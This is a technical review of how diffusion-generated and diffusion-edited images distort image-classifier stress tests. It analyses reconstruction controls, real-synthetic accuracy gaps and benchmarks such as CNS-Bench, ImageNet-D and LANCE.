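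The depth at which content begins to change varies with the task. The other purifier's ImageNet accuracy fell sharply at a depth of 0.4, but DiffPure's clean accuracy on the eyeglasses task was almost the same at 0.5 (93.77%) as at 0.4 (93.87%). *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) used Stable Diffusion to add noise to real photographs and then remove it, at a range of depths. At depths of 0.6 and above, the process could damage an airliner's engines and wheels, which distinguish one aircraft model from another, while a tabby cat remained recognisable.

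The study then fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, on the altered photographs and tested it on real ones. Accuracy on aircraft fell at every depth, but accuracy on ImageNet changed little below a depth of 0.5. Even at 0.5, training on the altered photographs worked considerably better than training on pictures generated from text, so the content of the generated pictures, as well as their texture, must have lowered accuracy. These results show what a network learns from altered pictures but not how an existing classifier responds to them, although the damage to the engines would affect a test as much as training.

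Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared ImageNet photographs with their purified copies. The copies from DiffPure had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.50 decibels, against 34.80 for those from their own purifier, which does not use a diffusion model. This means DiffPure's mean squared error was roughly eight times as large. In their examples, DiffPure changed the look of a kiwi, bread and a strawberry.

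Chen and Lu also argue that accuracy on ordinary test photographs understates the harm. A diffusion model moves a picture towards the photographs it was trained on. Classifiers often train on randomly recoloured, rotated and blended pictures, but diffusion models usually do not, so a classifier may recognise an unusual picture that the diffusion model then distorts. They report that diffusion purifiers are particularly sensitive to colour changes. If unusual scenes have the same effect as unusual colours, artefact and content interact in stress tests.

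### Training on reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures

Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, added noise to the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then denoised them with EDM, a diffusion model. They varied the depth, or number of noising steps, across the model's full range of 100 steps. At each depth, they trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the resulting images and tested it on real photographs.

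| Steps of noising | Accuracy on real test photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 (real photographs) | 89.52% |
| 30 | 88.84% |
| 50 | 87.41% |
| 70 | 85.76% |
| 100 (fully synthetic) | 84.15% |

Yamaguchi and Fukuda trained on reconstructions and tested on real photographs. A stress test does the reverse, so their 5.37-point loss does not show how an existing classifier would score on reconstructions.

Generation artefacts also do not seem to be the main reason for the loss. A network trained to separate real pictures from fully synthetic ones reached only 56.15% accuracy from the pixels and 58.91% from the frequencies, where 50% is chance, though a stronger detector might have found more. The share of real pictures that fell within the range of the reconstructions dropped sharply with depth, which suggests that the classifiers mainly lacked variety in their training data.

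Yamaguchi and Fukuda did show the reconstructions to a classifier trained on real photographs, but they measured its confidence instead of its accuracy. They used the entropy of its output,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p(j \mid x_i)\,\ln p(j \mid x_i)$$

where $p(j \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $j$ for picture $x_i$. Entropy is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. It fell as depth increased, and the pictures' internal features moved towards the centre of the real ones. Yamaguchi and Fukuda conclude that diffusion makes pictures more typical and easier to classify.

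A confident classifier can still be wrong. This diffusion model also received class labels, so it may have made each picture more typical of its class. A purifier cannot do that, because it receives no class label. But a stress-test prompt such as "a dog sled in mist" names the object, so the generated sled might be unusually typical. Regeneration could then raise accuracy and hide a weakness, even while the altered texture lowers accuracy.

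### The same filter on real and generated pictures

With pictures generated from text, which have no originals, the tester can instead apply the same low-pass filter, resizing or compression to them and to real photographs, and see whether the real-synthetic gap, the classifier's accuracy on real photographs minus its accuracy on generated pictures of the same classes, persists:

$$G = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad G_f = A^{f}_{\text{real}} - A^{f}_{\text{gen}}$$

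If the failures were caused by fine texture that the filter removes, the accuracy gap after filtering, $G_f$, should be smaller than the original gap, $G$. But a strong filter shrinks the gap whatever caused the failures. Suppose heavy blurring lowers accuracy from 90% to 12% on photographs and from 70% to 10% on generated pictures. The gap falls from 20 points to 2 because the classifier now fails on most images of both kinds. The filter therefore has to be mild enough to leave accuracy on photographs nearly unchanged, but a filter that mild may also leave much of the artefact in place.

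In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers on these pictures and compared them with classifiers trained on real photographs, testing both on real photographs. They also made the comparison with filtered pictures, training new classifiers for each filter so that none was tested on a type of filtering absent from its training. When all the pictures kept only low frequencies, the results closely followed those for unfiltered pictures. When they kept only high frequencies, the classifiers trained on generated pictures fell further behind those trained on photographs.

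A second pair of tests separated shape from texture. One classifier used depth maps, which record each point's distance from the camera but no colour or texture. The other, BagNet, uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it cannot use overall shape. The gap was smaller for depth maps than for ordinary pictures and larger for patches. More detailed prompts improved the depth-map results but barely improved the patch results. Generators evidently reproduce shape better than texture, and rewording the prompt does not fix the texture. However, the classifiers had been trained on generated pictures, so the experiment does not show that texture makes an existing classifier fail on such pictures.

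A gap that persists after filtering does not rule out artefacts either. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained ResNet-50 to name the model that had produced each picture. Accuracy was 100.00% when every picture first passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and the same when every picture passed through Qwen-Image's. When the researchers cut the pictures into patches and shuffled them, accuracy was 99.43% with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and 92.49% with patches of 8 by 8. Local traces of the source can survive the same treatment of every picture, so the tester can exclude only the artefacts that the filter removed.

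Ordinary image damage is a useful comparison for any of these experiments. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compares diffusion purifiers with JPEG compression, a reduced number of brightness levels and random noise. If JPEG compression changes a photograph as much as a round trip through the generator does, and lowers accuracy by as much, the classifier is probably sensitive to lost detail in general rather than to the generator in particular.

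### Why classifiers should respond differently

Adamkiewicz and colleagues draw on two earlier studies of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that these networks rely heavily on texture when they learn from ImageNet, and Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) studied their bias towards high frequencies. An autoencoder changes fine texture most, so a classifier that depends on fine texture should lose more accuracy than one that depends on shape.

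An experiment with three autoencoders shows how much the frequency band can matter. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real training photographs through each autoencoder, trained classifiers on the copies, and tested the classifiers on photographs that had not been through an autoencoder. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Autoencoder | All frequencies | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
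|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| SDXL | 69.7 | 62.8 | 37.1 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 63.4 | 37.7 |

Classifiers that could use only high frequencies lost about 14 points, while those that could use every frequency lost 2 or 3. The 2024 Flux autoencoder did about as much damage as the 2022 one. These classifiers were trained on the copies, so they could learn to rely more on the frequencies that survived. A classifier that is already trained cannot adapt this way, so if it relies on high frequencies, it might lose more than 2 or 3 points when tested on images that have been through the autoencoder.

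A tester could check whether texture is responsible by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely more on shape, using the same round-trip images. If the ordinary network loses clearly more accuracy, texture is a plausible cause of its failures on generated pictures too. If both networks fail equally often on an edited scene, texture is less likely to be the cause, although both may still be responding to some other artefact.

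### What a flat curve rules out

If a classifier keeps its full accuracy both after the autoencoder round trip and after a diffusion model noises and denoises the photographs to a depth of 0.2, the tester can largely dismiss the autoencoder as a cause of failure for this classifier on ordinary photographs. Artefacts could still cause failures on images edited with the same generator. Unlike the shallow treatment, changing a husky team's background from snow to mist requires heavy denoising under strong text guidance and may leave a seam around the dogs.

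Going deeper does not solve the problem, because the model then redraws parts of the objects. A drop at a depth of 0.5 could come from unnatural texture, an engine in the wrong place, or a scene that has become more typical of the generator's training data. Depths that keep the content fixed are generally too shallow for the large edits that testers care about. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve to greater depths is also unsafe, because ResNet-50 lost only about one point between depths of 0.2 and 0.3 but eleven between 0.3 and 0.4.

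A tester can at least check whether the shallow result holds for unfamiliar content by running the round trip on real photographs of both ordinary and unusual scenes. A larger loss on the unusual scenes would show that artefact and content interact.

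## Accuracy on photographs compared with accuracy on generated images

A round trip starts from a photograph, so the original and the output show nearly the same scene. Images generated from text have no matching photograph, so testers usually compare them with whatever photographs of the same classes they have. The real-synthetic gap, $G = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{gen}}$, is positive when a classifier is more accurate on the photographs. Published results imply gaps from about −26 to about +60 percentage points, depending on the prompts, the generator, the classifier and how the testers selected the images.

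The gap is hard to interpret because the two sets differ in their scenes as well as in their origin. Suppose someone could photograph exactly the scenes that the generator drew, and call the classifier's accuracy on those photographs $A_{\text{match}}$. Then

$$G = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{match}}) + (A_{\text{match}} - A_{\text{gen}})$$

The difference $A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{match}}$ is the effect of the scenes, and it is negative if the generator produces easier scenes than the dataset contains. The difference $A_{\text{match}} - A_{\text{gen}}$ is the effect of artefacts and wrong labels, and it is normally positive. In an invented example, a classifier scores 80% on the dataset's photographs, would score 90% on photographs of the generator's easier scenes, and scores 80% on the generated pictures. The gap $A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{gen}}$ is then zero, even though artefacts and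 wrong labels lower accuracy by 10 points.

Researchers cannot measure $A_{\text{match}}$ directly, but they can vary the prompts, the generator or the selection of pictures and see how the gap changes.

### Prompts that miss the class

One of the largest gaps comes from an early test of Stable Diffusion. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) generated ten images for each of 861 ImageNet classes and classified them with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer with 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The model classified an average of 4.16 of the ten images correctly, or 41.6%, which is about 47 points below its ImageNet accuracy.

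Much of this gap probably comes from pictures that do not show the class. Stöckl's prompts were definitions from WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes, and a definition need not name the thing it defines. The prompt for a dog, for example, described a domesticated member of the genus *Canis*. The classifier recognised an average of 7.18 pictures in ten for buildings but 2.72 for animals, and none for 162 of the 376 animal classes. Stable Diffusion's inability to draw a particular species from its definition would explain this difference more simply than unnatural texture, which would have to be far worse in animals than in buildings to be the main problem. Stöckl also counted as errors the black images that Stable Diffusion's safety filter substitutes for pictures it blocks, but these made up only 1.76% of the dataset.

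Stöckl treats the result as a measure of the generator and concludes that Stable Diffusion has learned little about animals. He also cites a 2022 study by Ali Borji, who found that classifiers did much worse on pictures from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney than on ImageNet photographs. Borji concluded that the classifiers have difficulty interpreting generated content. A large gap in accuracy is compatible with either explanation.

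### Fitting the class words to the dataset

If the prompt is at fault, a better prompt should narrow the gap. Textual inversion replaces the class name with a new "word" that software learns from the dataset's own photographs. It is the method that Vendrow and colleagues used to keep the food on their plates. The word is a list of numbers $v$ that takes the place of a word's usual code in the generator's text encoder. The software noises each photograph of the class to a random depth $t$, asks the generator to estimate the noise with $v$ in the prompt, and adjusts $v$ to reduce the error:

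$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, v)\big\|^2$$

The generator's weights $\theta$ do not change, so the new word can only produce images that the generator could already make.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, once from the plain class names and once from fitted words. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 68% on the pictures generated from class names and 74% on those generated from fitted words.

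They also report the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how far the feature statistics of two image sets lie apart. An image network converts each picture into a list of features. If the features of the real set have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated set have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

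A lower distance means the sets are more alike. The distance to ImageNet fell from 33.8 with class names to 27.1 with fitted words.

Both sets came from the same generator and passed through the same decoder, so the decoder's trace should be about equally strong in each. Most of the 6-point gain therefore probably comes from content and labels. A class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has separate "crane" classes for the bird and the machine), and a fitted word removes the ambiguity. The fitted word can also reproduce ImageNet's usual settings and camera angles. But the software fits $v$ to whole photographs, including their colours, sharpness and compression, so part of the gain may come from a closer match in appearance.

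The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because Dünkel and colleagues do not report ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of the same 100 classes. The nearest figure is its 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet's full validation set, which would put the gap at about 12 points with class names and 6 with fitted words. On generated images, Dünkel and colleagues found higher accuracy for the 100 classes in their benchmark than for all 1,000. If photographs of those classes are also easier than average, 80.2% is too low a baseline and the true gaps are larger. Running the classifier on the validation photographs of the 100 classes would settle this and would take little work.

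### Generated pictures that are easier than photographs

A classifier can also score higher on generated images than on photographs. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on 128,000 ImageNet photographs, about a tenth of the full training set. It scored 57.67% on real test photographs and 71.11% on generated images, a gap of −13.44 points. The generated images came from the diffusion model ADM and from StyleGAN-XL, an older type of generator that produces an image in a single pass.

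The paper's table gives exactly 71.11% for both generators. Results for two such different generators are unlikely to match to the second decimal place over 128,000 pictures each, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Even then, the direction of the gap would hold for at least one generator. The classifier was also trained on little data, and a fully trained one might show a smaller gap.

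Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, with StyleGAN-XL and with LSGM, a latent diffusion model. They trained one classifier from random weights and another from weights already trained on ImageNet.

| Test pictures | Starting from ImageNet weights | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 91.80% | 90.27% |
| LSGM | 93.54% | 90.09% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 98.68% | 97.25% |

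For LSGM the gap is −1.74 points with one classifier and +0.18 with the other, so its sign depends on how the classifier began its training. LSGM cannot generate a requested class, so Wang and colleagues had another classifier label its images and discarded those labelled with less than 80% confidence. They applied the same rule to StyleGAN-XL. Discarding doubtful images makes a test easier, and something else in LSGM's images may have offset this almost exactly, so the gap of 0.18 alone does not show that they are a fair substitute for photographs.

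These results also show that FID and the gap do not always rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were more accurate on StyleGAN-XL's images (FID 32.97) than on LSGM's (FID 16.55). In *CNS-Bench*, by contrast, a lower FID went with higher accuracy. FID increases when a generator produces strange images, which tend to lower accuracy, and also when it produces too many ordinary ones, which tend to raise accuracy.

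Wang and colleagues attribute the negative gap to the second of these tendencies, that generators draw typical examples and leave out rare ones, such as a car in the sea or a dog in a red hat. To test this, they computed each generated picture's loss under a classifier trained on photographs. The loss is low when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label. They also computed the loss of photographs under classifiers trained on generated pictures. Many more of the generated pictures than of the photographs had a loss close to zero. The photographs with the highest losses tended to show unusual but plausible features that the generators had apparently missed. StyleGAN-XL covered less of the real CIFAR-10 data than LSGM did, scoring 0.34 against 0.65 on a measure of coverage, and it also produced the easier test.

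This agrees with Yamaguchi and Fukuda's finding that a classifier was more confident about noised and denoised copies of photographs than about the originals. Wang and colleagues' evidence does not establish their further claim that, because the generators learned from photographs, unrealistic appearance is no longer a factor. A study by You and colleagues showed that networks can separate photographs from the output of diffusion models that learned from those same photographs, so a difference in appearance remains. High accuracy on generated pictures shows that this difference seldom prevents a correct answer on easy scenes, but not how much it would lower accuracy on scenes as varied as those in the photographs.

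Newer generators seem to produce images that are even easier to classify. The classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on generated images generally did worse on photographs as the generators became newer. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs scored 73.0%. When the prompts were only class names, one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, scored 45.5%, and one trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, scored 9.9%. These figures measure how useful generated images are for training a classifier, so quoting them as real-synthetic gaps would be a mistake.

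In a smaller experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues gave generated pictures to a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. It classified them well, and did better on pictures from newer generators. The researchers attribute both trends to newer generators producing a narrower range of pictures. Using features from CLIP, they drew a small neighbourhood around each real photograph and measured density, which is high when many generated pictures fall inside such neighbourhoods, and coverage, the share of photographs with at least one generated picture nearby. Many of the generators whose pictures were worst for training classifiers had high density and low coverage, meaning their pictures clustered around a limited set of photographs. Newer models also tended to place the object clearly in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background.

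Longer prompts reduce the problem. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced class names with detailed captions of real photographs, coverage rose and the difference between the two directions of testing shrank. Most stress tests use short prompts that give only a class name and one unusual setting, so the generator's defaults determine everything else in the image. An edited photograph keeps more of the untidiness of a real scene. A classifier might therefore fail more often on edited photographs than on images generated from text, even if editing did not leave stronger artefacts.

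### Snow, fog and rain at adjustable strength

Dünkel and colleagues built *CNS-Bench* to test how accuracy falls as a disturbance grows, for example from light snow to heavy snow. They chose fourteen disturbances, six of them kinds of weather or airborne dust and eight of them styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. For each combination of disturbance and class they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ that they add to the generator's weights $\theta$ at an adjustable strength $s$:

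$$\theta_s = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

With 100 classes this took 1,400 adapters. The training aims at a generator whose pictures are probable both for the plain class $c$ and for the class under the disturbance, $c_+$, such as "husky in heavy snow":

$$p_{\theta_s}(x \mid c) \propto p_\theta(x \mid c)\; p_\theta(x \mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed weight. The adapter stays off during the first quarter of the denoising, when the generator settles the layout of the picture. Starting from the same noise at each strength therefore gives a series of pictures in which roughly the same husky stands in roughly the same place while the snow deepens. Every picture in the series, including the one at strength zero, comes from the generator, so a fall in accuracy along the series is less likely to be due to the generator's ordinary traces. A stronger adapter could still leave stronger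 traces.

Dünkel and colleagues filtered out images that no longer showed their labelled class, and kept a series only if it passed the filter at every strength. This left 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. The table compares accuracy on the filtered images at strength zero with accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, which cover all 1,000 classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Filtered generated pictures at strength zero |
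|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 93% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 81% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 87% |

Before filtering, ResNet-50 scored 74% on pictures from fitted words, and the gap was probably positive. After filtering, the gap is about −11 points. Part of the change must come from removing pictures that did not show their class. But a picture that still shows its class clearly under the heaviest snow was probably very easy to recognise without it, so the filter also favours easy pictures. CLIP with ResNet-50 has the most negative gap, −26 points, which may be partly because the filter itself relies in part on CLIP. The generated pictures also hide differences between classifiers. ResNet-50 is almost 9 points better than ResNet-18 on photographs but only 1 point better on the generated ones.

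As the strength rose to 2.5, ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Dünkel and colleagues asked people whether the disturbance was clearly visible, and they said yes for 24% of pictures at strength 1.0, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. Accuracy at low strengths is therefore mostly based on pictures without obvious snow or fog. Many failures on the cartoon style appeared suddenly at about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have begun to answer "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. That answer does not match the label, but it has little to do with artefacts or with difficulty recognising the animal.

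Dünkel and colleagues used OOD-CV, a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object under conditions that include bad weather, to test whether their generated weather was realistic. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training photographs and generated images of the same ten classes in snow, fog and rain. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog. It remained higher than accuracy on the real photographs, which was 68.4% overall.

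| Weather in the real photographs | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

The fog figure is based on 24 photographs and could easily be 10 points too high or too low. But the difference of about 27 points across all 500 is far too large to be due to chance.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to other difficulties in the real photographs. OOD-CV labels each photograph with one condition, but a photograph of a snowy scene may also be noisy or small, or show an object that is partly hidden or cut off by the frame. The paper gives examples of such photographs. On this account, only the generated images isolate the effect of the weather.

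Generated weather that is too easy would produce the same result. The adapter tends to produce pictures that are probable for the plain class, and the layout is fixed before the snow is added, so the object tends to stay whole and prominent. A real snowstorm hides things and changes where people point their cameras. Testing the classifier on clear-weather photographs, with objects as small and as badly framed as those in the bad-weather set, could separate the two explanations. If it also scored about 68% on them, the framing would explain the score and the weather would matter little.

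A classifier trained only on photographs was right on about 95% of the mildly altered pictures, so artefacts cannot have lowered its accuracy on them by more than about 5 percentage points. That limit applies to a choice among ten broad kinds of object. It may not hold for a choice among 120 breeds of dog, which depends much more on fine texture.

### Test sets made of failures

Ordinary vision models lost 50 to 60 points on *ImageNet-D*, which shows how much selection can change the gap. The dataset uses 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of objects in varied settings. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", which combined each class with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

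At first, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP classified between 93.75% and 95.79% of these pictures correctly, depending on the kind of change, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet's photographs. The gap was therefore about −20 points, although part of that may reflect the choice of classes. CLIP made few errors despite the unusual backgrounds and materials and whatever artefacts Stable Diffusion had left.

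The developers then kept only pictures that four surrogate models had misclassified. The surrogates were two versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14, CLIP with ResNet-50, and an ordinary ResNet-50. The developers expected that pictures misclassified by several known models would also be misclassified by models they had not tried. The accuracy of new models did fall as they added surrogates, though more slowly after the fourth. The final set has 4,835 pictures. For training data, the developers later selected 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly, so the failures were a small minority.

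| Model | ImageNet | *ImageNet-D* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 12.00% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures in words, chose between only two answers: the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP had found most likely. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other models. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance. The smallest drop in accuracy in the full results was 13.93 points, for a version of the later model LLaVA-NeXT.

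Selecting pictures this way can increase the proportion that have artefacts. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 generated pictures (3%) have strong artefacts. A classifier fails on 60% of those and 5% of the rest, so 180 of its 665 failures, or 27%, are pictures with strong artefacts. The tester then keeps only the pictures that a second classifier also gets wrong. If both classifiers fail on 50% of the pictures with strong artefacts and 1% of the others, 150 pictures with strong artefacts and 97 others remain. Pictures with strong artefacts now make up 61% of the set.

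In general, if a share $\pi$ of the pictures carry artefacts, and the models all fail on a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the rest, then the share of artefact pictures among the selected failures is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

The result depends on the ratio $a/b$, which rises from 12 with one classifier to 50 with two because the artefacts mislead both classifiers, while their mistakes on clean pictures mostly differ. The ratio can also fall. If an artefact disturbs only networks that rely on fine texture, a second classifier of another type will recognise most of the affected pictures, and the tester will discard them. For example, if both classifiers fail on 10% of the pictures with artefacts and 3% of the others, the share of selected pictures that have artefacts falls to 9%. Selecting pictures with several models can therefore raise or lower the proportion with artefacts,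 depending on how similar the models are. Three of *ImageNet-D*'s four surrogates are versions of CLIP.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong labels, since every competent classifier is marked wrong on a picture that does not show its labelled class. *ImageNet-D* used people to check its labels. Graduate students screened the pictures, then workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered two questions about each one: whether they could recognise the object as the intended class, and whether someone could use it as one. Ten workers judged each picture. Every batch of up to 20 pictures included an obvious example of the class, an obvious non-example and two repeated pictures, and the developers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement.

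The checks make grossly wrong labels unlikely, but a picture needed to pass only one of the two questions. An object that could serve as a ladle therefore counts as a ladle even if most people would call it something else, and a classifier that picks the more common name is marked wrong. Neither question covered whether the texture looked natural. People can easily recognise a chair despite an artefact that might mislead a network, so such pictures would have passed.

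The developers also selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, keeping those on which the surrogates failed, and the new models did even worse on them than on *ImageNet-D*. CLIP with ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on the selected photographs and 21.9% on *ImageNet-D*, LLaVA scored 41.43% and 49.65%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 65.22% and 71.96%. Selecting failures can therefore cause a drop this large without any generator. Some ImageNet labels are wrong, and this method would have selected mislabelled photographs too, which may be why the photographs were harder. The developers present the result as proof that generated images reveal shared failures about as well as photographs do. It is also a reason not to treat a drop of 50 points as a measure of how badly models handle unusual scenes, because CLIP classified most of the unusual scenes in the original pool correctly.

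The developers tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to make a network rely more on shape. It scored 8.81% on *ImageNet-D*, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 10.22%. If unnatural texture caused most of the failures, the network trained to rely on shape should have done better. But the developers had already removed every picture that any surrogate model could recognise, and those may have included the pictures in which texture was the only obstacle.

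In the other experiment, the developers continued training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, either alone or with 111,098 extra pictures. These were either more ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly.

| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | *ImageNet-D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
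| Easy generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The generated pictures raised accuracy on *ImageNet-D* by 17.46 points more than the extra photographs did. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs in unusual settings, their advantage was 1.34 points, so some of what the network learned evidently applies to real scenes. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ImageNet and their own generated pictures. Accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions not made by diffusion models, but fell by about 2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

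Most of the gain on *ImageNet-D*, however, did not carry over to ObjectNet. The easy pictures and the hard ones came from the same generator and the same list of prompts. The network may have learned to ignore Stable Diffusion's artefacts, become familiar with how Stable Diffusion renders a plunger, or benefited from seeing more unusual combinations, such as a plunger on a badminton court. Repeating the training with another generator's pictures from the same prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the gain on *ImageNet-D* stayed near 17 points, the unusual combinations would be the likely reason. If it fell sharply, the network must have learned something particular to Stable Diffusion, either its artefacts or the way it renders objects.

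## Reconstruction and null-edit controls in stress tests

When the test images are edited photographs rather than pictures generated from text, the tester can run a null edit on the originals. Prabhu et al. and Li et al. both did this and concluded that generation had little to do with their classifiers' failures, but their own figures support a weaker conclusion.

### Edited captions in *LANCE*

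Prabhu and colleagues chose 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sled, howler monkey and swimming cap, because classifiers tend to recognise them by their surroundings. A captioning model described each photograph. A language model then changed one thing in the caption, such as the background, an adjective or the kind of picture ("photo" to "painting"), and Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited the photograph to match.

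The two controls were reconstructions and random edits. For the reconstructions, the software inverted each photograph and regenerated it with its caption unchanged. For the random edits, a language model replaced one randomly chosen word of the caption, and the software edited the photograph to match the new caption. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | Random edits | Targeted edits |
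|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |

Prabhu and colleagues infer from the reconstructions that image generation did not cause the drop on targeted edits. The reconstructions do show that inverting and decoding a photograph barely reduced the accuracy of these four classifiers. The percentages are consistent with a set of 576 photographs, so CLIP's loss of 0.35 points would amount to two photographs.

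Even this result is less precise than it looks, because gains and losses can cancel. If ten of ResNet-50's answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{20}/576$, or about 0.8 percentage points, and a true drop in accuracy of 1.5 points would be compatible with the observed zero.

### A weaker dose

The more serious problem is that the control adds less artefact than the edit it is supposed to represent. Prabhu and colleagues report that the FID from the original photographs was 13.6 for the reconstructions, 51.6 for the random edits and 55.4 for the targeted edits. By this measure, the reconstructions were about a quarter as far from the photographs as the targeted edits.

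The method makes such a difference likely because text guidance has almost no effect until the caption changes. The software also copies the original image's self-attention maps for only 40% to 90% of the steps, and it has to copy them for fewer steps when the change is large.

FID reflects changes in content as well as artefacts, so some of the gap between 13.6 and 55.4 must come from the requested mist and schnauzers. FID also tends to be higher for smaller sets, which makes the small difference between the two edited sets hard to interpret. The figures don't show how much artefact the edits added, but they do remove the basis for the inference, because a classifier may tolerate the slight disturbance of a reconstruction and still fail under a stronger one.

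Prabhu and colleagues also asked people how easily they could tell that AI had generated the edited pictures, and the average realism score was 4.2 out of 5. This is reassuring about visible faults but gives little information about fine texture, which networks can use to identify generated pictures even when people see nothing wrong.

### Random edits as a stricter control

The random edits come closer to the targeted edits in the amount of generation artefact they introduce, since they also use a new caption and so apply guidance again. On random edits, ConvNeXt lost nothing and ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 on targeted edits. ViT-B lost 3.5 points on random edits and 6.4 on targeted edits, while CLIP lost 6.1 and 8.0.

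Which classifier looks most sensitive to content therefore depends on the control. When the loss on targeted edits is measured from the reconstructions, CLIP loses the most (7.6 points) and ConvNeXt the least (4.1). When it is measured from the random edits, ResNet-50 loses the most (4.8 points) and CLIP the least (1.9).

Random edits change content as well as introducing artefacts, so CLIP's 6.1-point drop can't be attributed to artefacts alone. Replacing a word can add a new object to the picture or remove one that helped the classifier. Prabhu and colleagues list two constraints on the replaced word, but neither prevents it from being the class name, so some random edits may have removed the labelled object.

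Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses, hints at this. It fell by 2.1 to 3.6 points on random edits and by 2.6 to 3.6 points on targeted ones. The drops are similar for all four classifiers, although their ordinary accuracy differs widely. If about 3% of the pictures in each set no longer showed their class, every classifier would lose roughly that much. A few badly damaged pictures could produce the same pattern.

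CLIP's large loss may also come from how the researchers selected the pictures. They kept a random edit only if CLIP scored the picture as more similar to the new word than to the old one, and they applied a similar rule to the targeted edits. This favours pictures in which CLIP responds strongly to whatever the edit added, which could make it less likely to predict the labelled class. The researchers did not use the other classifiers to select pictures.

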